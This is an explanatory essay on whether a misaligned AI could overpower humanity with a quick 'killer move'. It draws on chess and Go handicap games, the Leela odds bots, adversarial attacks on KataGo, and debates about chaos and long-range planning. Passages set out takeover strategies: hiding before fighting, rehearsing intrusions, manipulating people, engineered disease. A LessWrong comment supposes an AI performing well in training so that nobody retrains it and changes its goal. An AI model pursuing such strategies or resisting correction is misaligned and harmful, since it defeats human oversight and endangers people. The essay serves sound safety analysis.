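# Killer moves: whether a misaligned AI could win quickly in the real world

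## The argument from games and the question it leaves open

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would oppose. A weak misaligned system is mostly a nuisance, since somebody notices the problem and switches it off. The serious worry is about a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover in two parts: advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity, and it might be able to overpower humanity. These are separate issues, and people who argue about the second very often use chess as an example.

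To win, a misaligned AI would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to take complete control of the world. A new AI would start with no territory or army, and it would run on computers that people own, power and repair. Unless it gathered strength slowly, it would need a killer move, an action that lets a party with few resources win the whole conflict quickly and leaves the other side no effective reply. The best-known candidate is the rapid development of self-replicating nanotechnology, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves.

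The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a version of the question in 2008. Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, whose backers think its costs will soon fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes Miles's conclusion that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". On this view, there is little point in working through the details of the fight.

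The comparison rests on the fact that a spectator can be nearly certain who will win a game without knowing how. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* illustrates this with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player. Anyone who could reliably predict Carlsen's moves would be as good as he is, but it takes no skill to predict that he will beat an amateur.

Under the Elo system, a chess player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Carlsen's peak of 2882 as the highest human rating and puts the best chess programs above 3600. With a gap of 720 points, Carlsen would score about one point every 64 games. For titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, the formula gives a chance of one in 1.3 million against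 the program Stockfish. As titotal says, estimates are crude across gaps this large, but nobody doubts that the program would win.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument from games to the real world. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. They explain that this can be true even in a game whose rules everybody knows, such as chess. The rules determine the consequences of every move, but no mind can work them all out, and a stronger player knows more of them. A surprising move from a stronger player therefore shows that the weaker player has probably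 missed something about chess and should be less hopeful of winning. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book likewise treats loss of control as the "one easy call" in a future whose details are hard to foresee.

In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), a podcast interview, Miles says that he is guaranteed to lose to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but that he loses only a game of Go. If the program misbehaves, its makers can turn it off and adjust it. For a general system, he argues, the whole world is the board, and turning it off is a move it can anticipate and block. He makes the same point in a second interview, Byford and Miles (2021), *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, where he describes a general AI as a narrow one whose domain is physical reality.

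So far the argument shows that greater skill can make an outcome predictable. But Carlsen's victory is predictable because he has a long record of games in which both players began with the same sixteen pieces. There is no record of wars between humanity and a superintelligence, and nobody thinks the two sides would start out equal.

### The extra queen

This is the step titotal disputes. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a handicap, and titotal beat Stockfish nine times out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. If a vastly cleverer player can always find a plan good enough to make up for missing resources, Stockfish should have found one. So titotal concludes that, for any level of intelligence, some shortage of resources makes the task too difficult.

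*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* contains a similar objection, based on a calculation rather than the result of a match. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, has a chess rating of around 3500. At 200 rating points per pawn, losing its queen should lower its rating to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

Humanity would start with an advantage far larger than one queen. If people discovered a misaligned system early, titotal writes, it might face all the world's militaries while still depending on humans for its electricity and servers, and it would be hard to stop a missile strike on those servers through intelligence alone. But titotal doesn't claim to know what a queen is worth outside chess. Generals have won battles while badly outnumbered. Secret information, new technology, betrayal and the large number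 of possible strategies all favour the cleverer side, and chess has almost none of these factors.

The most common objection is to the words "discovered early". A reader of the essay argues that no superintelligence would let humans learn of a fight before it had made sure of winning. Another, in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, adds that stories in which a weak AI goes to war with everyone give it a worse strategy than a human in its place would choose, since a human would first hide, make allies and collect resources. This is a fair complaint about the stories, but it does not establish that hiding would work. That depends on how closely people are watching and on whether an earlier, clumsier system has already tried hiding and put them on guard.

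The argument from games can be defended without any special move. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* predicts that an AI would win by making slightly but consistently better decisions, and illustrates this with Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Suppose that every 1,500 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by three. An average player has about 2,000 points and the best have about 14,000, which is eight steps, so the odds are 3^8, or 6,561 to one. But these odds are for "an otherwise even game", and titotal says humanity would not be playing an even game. The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, so the more intelligent side wins by definition, whatever weapons the other side holds.

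Holden Karnofsky argues more directly in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He supposes that AIs of roughly human ability come to outnumber people and control more resources. The AIs would then have the extra queen, and titotal's objection would no longer apply. But they would need time to gain that advantage, and the people they were overtaking could see it happening. They could win while still weak only if they had a killer move.

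### What a killer move would have to do

Such a move has to meet five conditions.

1. A party in a weak starting position can reach it. A plan that opens with the AI owning a thousand factories assumes most of the victory.
2. The party can prepare it unnoticed, or at least without anyone grasping what the preparations are for.
3. The party can carry it out before the other side responds.
4. The other side cannot counter it afterwards, whether by containing the damage, repairing it or improvising a defence.
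5. The party that makes the move survives it and can go on acting.

Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. An ambitious technology may be impossible to counter but need so much equipment and testing that somebody notices. A very destructive attack may be quick but also take down the power grid the attacker runs on.

Checkmate in chess is close to a killer move. It ends the game at once, however many pieces the loser has left, and beginners with a big lead often fall to it. But the rules make it rare for a player who is behind to checkmate a careful opponent. Both players see the whole board, they take turns, and they can gain a piece only by moving a pawn to the far side. A player with fewer pieces can also make fewer threats because, as titotal puts it, "you need to use pieces to trap pieces".

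The real world has no such list of pieces and legal moves. One participant in the LessWrong discussion calls chess "tight", meaning that it seems to have no hidden exploits, while reality might. Another points out that people don't take turns in real life, so a fast enough machine could make a thousand moves for each one its opponent makes. An inventor can also introduce something the other side has never seen, which is like adding a new piece to the board.

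Go offers some evidence that people can study something for thousands of years and still miss a great deal, even when the rules are fixed. According to Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, AlphaZero taught itself the game and far surpassed every human within eight hours. The article also quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that no human "has touched the edge of the truth of Go". If people overlooked that much on a small board, they have probably overlooked something in biology and engineering. But AlphaZero found a better way to play from an equal start, which is only weak evidence that a side with almost nothing could win with a single move.

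Loose rules also help the defenders, because a state under attack can change some of the rules, which a chess player cannot do. One LessWrong commenter, who thinks human institutions would be easy to bring down, claims that Operation Bernhard, the Nazi scheme to forge British banknotes, came close to wrecking the monetary system. Someone else replies that a government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances and then issued a more secure note.

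### Two ways the comparison can fail

If killer moves exist, a resource advantage protects people less than it would in an odds game. An extra queen is valuable because the game lasts long enough for the player to use it. Similarly, an army helps only if there is a war to fight, and a killer move would be over before the army had a target. Titotal's games would then make humanity look safer than it is, because they measure the value of extra pieces in a setting where players nearly always have time to use them.

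The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the value of skill. Nobody can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because the game is so small that skill above a low threshold makes no difference. AISafety.info accepts that its argument matters only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly effective ones. The world is surely large enough, but it may be too unpredictable for clever plans to work.

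One of titotal's critics on LessWrong received the reply that acting in the world means trying to control what physicists call chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Someone far cleverer than a meteorologist would hardly do better at forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. On this view, greater intelligence would help on average over many attempts, but a struggle for control of the world might happen only once.

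A commenter in a separate discussion, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues the opposite, that where small causes have large effects, an agent that knew a system's state and dynamics could steer it with very weak pushes. A strong objection is that an agent with that knowledge could also predict the system, so if the system is unpredictable in practice, the agent doesn't have the knowledge. Steering by constant small corrections would require less knowledge, but the agent would have to keep watching and acting, which is awkward if it is trying to stay hidden.

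In his interview with Byford, Miles describes the limiting case, a universe of complete chaos where nothing an agent did would bear any relation to what happened next. Intelligence would be useless there. Our universe, he says, is regular and has causes that an agent can learn. Some parts of it are more regular than others. A molecule that behaves one way in a test tube will behave the same way in the next one, but a plan that needs six governments to misread the same report in the same week can't rely on that kind of regularity. So both failures could occur together, with killer moves available in engineering while the politics around them remained impossible to plan. Chaos would then do little to stop a weapon from working, but it would do more to undermine the secrecy beforehand and the attacker's prospects afterwards.

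### Possible, in time, and in control

Arguments about killer moves often conflate three claims: that the move is physically possible, that an AI could develop it in time, and that it would leave the AI in control. Evidence for one claim can provide no support for the others. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that algae are already solar-powered, micron-wide factories that copy themselves. This is good evidence that such machines can exist, but it doesn't show how long an AI would take to design a new kind for a particular purpose.

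*Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", treats timing as a separate issue. It lists among the chapter's topics whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a "decisive technological advantage". That phrase means less than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", because a technology could be decisive at killing people and still leave its owner with nobody to run the power stations.

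Some writers think an AI wouldn't need exotic technology. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that fairly straightforward advances in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots are enough to kill people en masse, and that the real danger is AI strategists who can combine such weapons in a worldwide coup. It is easy to accept that such a coup is physically possible, but it would be difficult in practice because the AI would have to acquire, conceal and maintain a great many weapons.

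A killer move has to be possible, be ready in time, and leave the AI in control. If, for illustration, each condition has an even chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all three is one in eight. Believers in killer moves can answer that an AI needs only one that works. AISafety.info's list of options runs from financial markets and hacking to engineered disease, and ends with things nobody has thought of. If ten moves each had a one in eight chance and were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74 per cent. But the moves are not independent. Many need laboratories or human helpers, and all of them leave the AI needing electricity afterwards, so a single obstacle could defeat most of them at once.

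## What handicap games show about skill against resources

A handicap lets us measure skill and material on the same scale. If a player scores 50% against someone rated 600 points higher who starts without a knight, then a knight is worth 600 rating points between those two players. Titotal's games against Stockfish gave an early estimate of how much material cancels out superhuman skill, but the estimate was far too low, mainly because Stockfish was the wrong program to test.

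### What a rating predicts

Under the Elo formula, every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Titotal's rating of 1100 is 2449 points below Stockfish 14's estimated 3549. That gap is about 6.12 steps of 400 points, so the odds against him are 10^6.12, or about 1.3 million, to one.

The formula predicts an average score, which differs from the chance of winning when draws are common. Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of games between elite grandmasters end in draws. An even score in a handicap match between strong players can therefore include very few wins.

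The figure of 1.3 million is also an extrapolation. People mostly play opponents near their own strength, so the formula has to connect an amateur to Stockfish through a long chain of players, multiplying the odds at each link. Small errors along the chain compound. Titotal suspects the amateur's true chance of winning is about that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

The formula also works in reverse. A player who scores a fraction *s* of the points has performed at a rating 400 × log10(*s*/(1 − *s*)) above the opponent's, which is about 380 points at a score of 90 per cent. An 1100 player who scores 90 per cent against Stockfish with an extra queen has therefore performed at a rating of about 3930, so the queen made up for about 2,800 points of skill.

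### An amateur against Stockfish

Stockfish played at the strongest level available on Lichess, a free chess website, with one second per move. Titotal's results are below, with his own estimates of the rating he was playing at.

| Stockfish starts without | Titotal's lead in material | Result | Equivalent rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rook | 14% | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | About 2750 |
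| Two bishops | 18% | Two wins and two losses in the games he describes | About 3549 |
| A queen | 30% | Nine wins and one loss | About 3900 |

His method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), each side starts with 39 points, and Stockfish without its queen has 30. Once the players have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the score is 27 to 18. The human's lead has grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. Stockfish still lost at queen odds when it was given longer to think.

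The rook and the two bishops differ by only one point. Titotal explains the gap between the two handicaps by pointing out that a rook spends the opening stuck in the corner. Until it gets out, the human is in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time the rook can join in, most of the human's lead has gone. So a resource counts for little until its owner can use it. The same must be true of an army that has no orders, or of a laboratory whose staff have not yet heard of the disease they are supposed to stop.

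A lead is also worth more to a good player than to a bad one. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who is rated about 2400 and breaks even with students rated around 1800 when he starts without one of his knights. Kaufman thinks an 1800 player can give the same handicap to a 1400 player, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. So a knight is worth about 600 rating points near the top of this range and 200 near the bottom. Between average eight-year-olds it might be worth 50, because both children often leave pieces where they can be taken.

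These figures are hard to reconcile with the result of titotal's games at queen odds. If a knight is worth 300 rating points to an 1100 player, and a queen is worth two or three knights, a queen should be worth about 800 points. This rough calculation suggests that a good club player rated 1900 could give titotal a queen and have an even game. Stockfish, rated more than 1,600 points above that player, lost nine games out of ten. Human grandmasters have done better, despite being weaker than Stockfish. Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He relied on his opponents running short of time, but most of them were much stronger than titotal.

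### Optimal play and exploitative play

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply. This works extremely well when the two sides start level, because a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid usually weakens the player who sets it. The same method is close to useless when Stockfish is a queen down. Every move then loses against perfect replies, so the method gives little basis for choosing a move that sets a human a difficult problem over one that merely delays checkmate. Players who practise endings against Stockfish have noticed that its king sometimes moves away from the fighting to delay mate by a few moves, which leaves its other pieces without help and makes the win easier.

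Exploitative play means choosing moves using a model of the particular opponent. Suppose a risky move wins if the opponent misses the one good reply and loses at once otherwise. The move always fails against a perfect player, but it scores 0.3 points on average against someone who misses such replies 30 per cent of the time. A slow, certain defeat would score zero.

In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), a forum discussion, Kaufman argues that there are "no 'strongest chess moves' in a lost position", unless strongest means postponing checkmate as long as possible. Another programmer replies, correctly, that any engine can still rank the moves. Kaufman answers that most evaluation functions are unreliable when one side has no queen, so the ranking is often worthless. Stockfish's developers have tuned it on ordinary games, which never start with one side missing a queen.

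The stronger player's choice of problems can greatly affect how often a human loses a lead. Suppose a human must make three serious mistakes to lose a large lead, and a game contains 30 difficult moves. A human who errs on one difficult move in 20 will make at least three mistakes in about 19 per cent of games. If the stronger player can steer towards positions where the human errs on three in 20, the figure rises to about 85 per cent. Exchanging pieces helps the human by reducing the number of difficult moves, and a longer clock helps by reducing the error rate. With a bigger lead, the human can make more mistakes before losing it.

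### Training a program to play from behind

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its volunteers have built versions called the Leela odds bots, which specialise in playing with pieces missing. Kaufman runs most of them on computers at his home. For the first year, the bots used the ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes an engine play as though its opponent were weaker. The volunteers then began to fine-tune networks on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play (Leela Chess Zero, 2024).

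In Kaufman's forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, one of the developers describes how an odds network is trained. It always plays the same colour, with a piece missing, against a network trained on human games. It therefore learns how to play from behind and how a human is likely to play with the lead, which lets it look for moves that humans tend to overlook. The developers used to generate about 100,000 games for a new network and now generate 400,000 or more. They start from a strong existing network because Kaufman expects that starting from scratch would take millions of games.

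More calculation did not automatically help. A chess engine searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and a deeper search finds the refutations of the engine's own tricks, so it stops trying them. In early 2025 Kaufman wrote in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that giving Leela more time would have made it play worse. The developers' remedy, called search contempt, fixes the model of the human at some depth so that the simulated human does not become a better player as the search continues, and it made Leela much stronger. Extra search was harmful until the program had a realistic model of its opponent, which is evidence against treating intelligence as one quantity of which more is always better.

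A player who faced the bot on Lichess attributed its success to human gullibility and doubted that the method would work as well against other engines. Kaufman disagrees in the discussion of his *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He says the side with less material should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, because being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four. In his tests, a human rated 2500 and a human-like program of the same strength do about equally well against the bots.

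### How far the threshold moved

In March 2025, soon after the developers introduced search contempt, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a human needed to break even in games with five minutes per player plus three seconds a move. The rating was about 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds, and 3200 at knight odds. Magnus Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131, so on this estimate even he would have lost a fast match in which he started with an extra knight.

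Titotal's Lichess blitz rating is 1200. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 1,350 points gives him an expected score of about one point in 2,400 games. He had scored nine out of ten against Stockfish with the same extra queen. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him because he would do better with more time than Kaufman's estimate allows. Even so, the experiment's result for queen odds was off by well over a thousand rating points.

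The Spectator reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a blitz match to the knight-odds bot 14–2. In 2025 he also played the rook-odds bot, and Kaufman gives the result as seven wins for Leela, two for Nakamura and five draws. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make a bigger difference. A third match, at queen odds with only about a minute per player, ended in a tie.

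Lichess makes its games public, so anyone can sort them by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. One player did this for fourteen handicaps, ranging from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks, and warned that the results make Leela look stronger than it is. He tended to win a little more often than the results implied, and he thought that ratings calculated from them were a couple of hundred points too high. Some of the data come from very few people, and a single user who had played more than a thousand games caused a bump in one graph.

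The same discussion includes a near-beginner who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess. He played Leela with its bishops and knights removed, drew once by stalemate, and won on the ninth attempt. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, so after an exchange or two it had few moves left to search. The developers have made the bots much stronger, but even someone who hardly plays can still beat them if enough of their pieces are removed.

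The bots have kept improving. Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* puts the average gain from one new network at about a hundred points, and his tests of a larger network for queen odds in December 2025 showed about fifty more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public test in March 2026 in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could win more than they lost over 30 consecutive games. After 300 games at the fastest time limits, Leela had scored over 86 per cent against the strongest entrants, and Kaufman lengthened the clock slightly. Several grandmasters then failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the challenge by 20 points to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

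Kaufman puts Leela's fair rating in this form of the game at about 2800. He adds that people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, and that it often steered toward blocked positions where a human could hardly make progress without giving back some of the lead. Draws were fairly easy to get because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was far behind.

### What the clock is worth

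Nearly all these results come from fast games, and people have done better with more time to think. In 2024 or early 2025 the American grandmaster Awonder Liang played 14 games at knight odds. According to Leela Chess Zero (2025), he won one, drew seven and lost six. He drew four and lost six of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, so he won one and drew three of the four slower games. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin then played a match of eight games with an hour on the clock and won it by two wins to one, with five draws, though this was before search contempt.

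Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a better test. In November 2025, club players and masters played 31 games against Leela at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 people at once on a single graphics card. The humans averaged an international rating of 2166, and Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Every human who won scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some lost with scores as high as 92. The humans who won simplified into endings, while those who lost mostly overlooked something deep in a complicated position that a master might have seen with more time.

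From this event, Kaufman estimated that a human breaks even in slow chess at an international rating of about 2400 with an extra rook and 2600 with an extra knight. He compared the event with Leela's blitz games against the world's top fifty and found that the longer time limit was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. That is a little more than the usual 500, and far more than the difference of about 200 between an extra rook and an extra knight.

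The best players would therefore still expect to win a slow match with an extra knight. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, made the same judgement in *at classical time control(assume for the discussion 90+30)*. He added that if top players scored 50 per cent at some handicap, they would learn from the games and do better in a rematch. Xiong's recovery after a bad first day fits this, and he said earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him.

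### Go and StarCraft

Go players even out a game by letting the weaker side put extra stones on the board before play starts. This allows much finer adjustments than removing pieces does in chess. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, can reportedly run on home hardware and play an even game against the world's best players after giving them three or four stones. With nine stones, the traditional maximum, it would almost certainly lose.

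KataGo's main developer says that it has had only a little training in how to beat weaker players. In some of its practice games, one side may search up to eight times as many lines as the other, and the network is told about the difference. The side with more computing power learns to seek positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes, while the side with less learns to keep the game simple. Because one network plays both sides, any trick that relies on a particular weakness soon stops working. The network should therefore learn general ways to use an advantage in thinking, which makes it a better model of the problem than a bot that has memorised human weaknesses. Nobody seems to have trained a Go bot specifically for handicap games against humans, as the Leela volunteers did for chess, so the estimate of three or four stones may also prove too low.

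In both board games, the players take turns and can see everything. In StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, a player sees only what is near his own units and can act as fast as his hands allow. In late 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. However, it could view all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around, and in battles it issued bursts of precise commands that no human could match. In a live game in January 2019, one of the two professionals beat a version that had to use the camera. He kept raiding its base with a small flying force, and AlphaStar kept bringing its whole army back to deal with it.

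Later that year DeepMind reported a version, under stricter limits on speed, that ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. DeepMind had trained special opponents solely to find weaknesses in the main program's play, because ordinary self-play had left too many. Both sides in StarCraft start with equal resources, so AlphaStar's results don't measure how many rating points an army is worth. They do show that speed can win battles without a cleverer plan, and that a program can be very good at a complicated game and still fail to defend against a simple raid.

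### Weak players who beat superhuman programs

The clearest examples of something like a killer move inside a game come from Go, where the weaker player made the move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and used KataGo's own network to predict replies when it searched ahead. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the program easily.

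Its main trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then quietly surround the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge part of the board at once. People can learn to do this without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games with it. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

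KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it won 91 per cent of its games. They also tried defending with repeated rounds of attack and defence, and with a different type of network. New attackers beat these programs most of the time too, usually with a variation on the same ring.

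So a very skilled player can still have a flaw that lets a much weaker player win outright, and one attempt to fix the flaw does not remove it. This offers sceptics about AI takeover some comfort, since it suggests that people might find such flaws in a misaligned system. But the argument also applies to human institutions, which nobody has tested nearly as hard as attackers have tested KataGo. The programs that attack KataGo are closely related to those that play at a handicap. In the thread Kaufman started, one of the Leela developers suggests using the search method from the KataGo attacks to improve Leela's play from behind.

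### From the board to the world

Handicap games bear on the general claim that a sufficiently clever player can overcome any shortage of resources. That claim would look much stronger if Leela had kept winning however many pieces Kaufman took away. But we can learn almost nothing about a conflict between humanity and an AI from the specific handicap at which a particular amateur beats Stockfish, as one critic of titotal's essay complained and titotal accepts.

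Handicap games also give reason for caution about anyone's estimate of where the threshold lies. According to Kaufman, a decade before his 2025 estimates, the best engine was about level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz at knight odds, and people would have taken an even game at queen odds as a joke. These were experts on a game that people have studied for centuries and whose rules they knew completely, but they misjudged what was possible because they relied on programs that nobody had built to play at odds. Anyone who sees a current AI system fumble a long, adversarial task and concludes that humanity's lead is safe may be making the same mistake. People could also overestimate what AI can do, since the world might offer fewer usable tricks than a chessboard does.

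The successful human players knew from the first move that they were in a fight, exchanged pieces to leave the computer fewer options, and did much better with an hour to think than with three minutes. Governments could imitate some of this by keeping vital equipment off the network or by requiring slow, separate approval for dangerous orders, but a killer move is meant to leave them no time to think.

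The Leela networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games that all began from the same few positions, and the attackers of KataGo practised against a copy of it that never changed. A misaligned system could rehearse parts of its plan in a similar way, by trying an intrusion on copies of the target's software or practising persuasion in many conversations. But it could not rehearse the whole conflict even once, and its opponents would keep changing while it learned. Skill at exploiting weaknesses should therefore carry over best to targets that exist in many similar copies and worst to a unique political crisis.

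## How far intelligence carries in real-world strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that a future AI may far outperform every human in many fields. But they doubt this would help it much with the plans a takeover would require, which run for years and depend on how large numbers of people behave.

Barak and Edelman's argument relies on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a computer program, a scientific paper or the design for a bridge. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been tried. Designing a bridge that may stand for a century counts as short-term work because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, whereas a plan to enrich a country over a generation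 can't be tested in advance. They expect AI to be superb at engineering and hacking, but to have little or no advantage as the head of a company or a government.

### Humans with AI tools

Barak and Edelman think that by the time anyone builds an AI that can pursue long-term goals, people will have many powerful AIs that write software, find security holes and design proteins without having long-term plans of their own. A misaligned AI would have to beat people who were using all of these, whereas stories about AI takeover usually set it against people as they are today. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with AI engineers and a human chief executive and the other run entirely by AI, and ask how much better the second would do.

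On this view, someone who expects an AI takeover has to show both that AIs with long-term goals will exist and that they will have a large advantage in several important fields over equally advanced AIs without such goals. Barak and Edelman doubt this partly because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Physicists needed several scientific revolutions to discover quantum mechanics, but lecturers now teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A chief executive could ask an AI for a recommendation, check its explanation of how sales would rise, and then decide. A firm run entirely by AI would gain an advantage only where the best strategy has no short explanation, just as the full case for sacrificing a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies.

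Barak and Edelman also give a technical reason, which is that reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding success, and this becomes harder as the reward gets further away. If each step of a plan carries a 1 per cent chance of a dead end, a plan of 100 steps reaches its reward about 37 per cent of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. They were writing when GPT-3 was the standard example of a language model, and their remark that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games is now out of date. The arithmetic still applies to any task that gives no reward until the end.

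Chess casts some doubt on the value of a human chief executive advised by AI. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, one reader asks how easily the AI adviser could become the one in charge. Another thinks the human-led side would keep an advantage in practice, because it would seem less dangerous and so win allies more easily.

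The tools also have to do what people want. Another commenter points out that chatbots already fail at this in small ways. A longer comment argues that training on short tasks could produce a system with a long-term goal, and that the system would perform well so that nobody retrained it and changed that goal. Some AI assistants might then be working against humanity, and a government that relied on them to guard its networks could be worse off than one that had none.

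### How quickly a forecast goes bad

Barak and Edelman doubt the AI strategist mainly because prediction has diminishing returns. For near-term events, a sophisticated method can be far more accurate than a crude one. As the date gets further away, both get worse, until neither does better than a simple rule of thumb. For the weather three months from now, that rule is to use the average for the time of year.

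The mathematics of chaos explains why extra knowledge helps so little. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state multiplies at a roughly constant rate. If errors double every two days, an error that begins at size *e* has grown to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days. Call *L* the size at which the error makes the forecast useless. The forecast then lasts for

*T* = 2 × log2(*L*/*e*) days.

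*T* depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so even a huge improvement in accuracy has only a small effect on it. Knowing the starting state 1,000 times more accurately adds 2 × log2(1,000), or about 20 days. Knowing it a million times more accurately adds about 40 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require reducing the starting error by a factor of about 10^55.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 conference paper, gives an example in which a number is repeatedly squared and reduced by 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the next value is −1.65. If these numbers are positions in metres and the first measurement is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast stays useful for about 49 steps. A measurement a million times finer extends this to 74 steps, which means the error grows by a factor of about 1.7 per step. Even a measurement at the Planck length, which the paper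 treats as the finest possible, would allow a forecast only about three times as long as the original.

Pinball is harder to predict. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as wide as a disk.

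People may be unpredictable for similar reasons. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaos in networks of neurons typically sets in within a second. An AI might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing thousands of remarks on the copy. Where the brain's behaviour is chaotic, the copy would soon behave differently from the original, however good it was. The AI would then have to rely on general knowledge of how people react, as human manipulators do.

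But chaos makes only some facts about a system unpredictable. In the calculator example, nobody can forecast the hundredth value from an imperfect measurement, but it is certain to lie between −2 and 2. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects in the LessWrong discussion that wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods instead of wandering around a fixed average. Barak replies that a trend like this is the predictable part of the future, and that a simple rule captures it as well as a complicated one. His reply is reasonable for forecasting the size of the economy, but less convincing for changing the trend, because an engineer can know that technology improves without knowing how to build the next machine.

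### Acting without a forecast

A planner only needs to predict what the plan depends on. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a sensible user would ask an AI for plans, and a good planner would offer ones that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". For example, a general who can't tell whether it will rain can issue waterproof boots. AI Impacts suggests that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by aiming for parts of the table where the ball's path is less chaotic. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that people solve hard sudoku puzzles even though these are mathematically equivalent to some chaotic systems.

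A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the more someone can influence an outcome, the less they need an accurate long-range forecast. Someone with central heating, for example, can keep their house at 20 degrees all winter without predicting the weather. But control has to be acquired first, and a misaligned system that has just escaped from its developers has very little of it, so it would depend on prediction far more than the governments trying to find it would.

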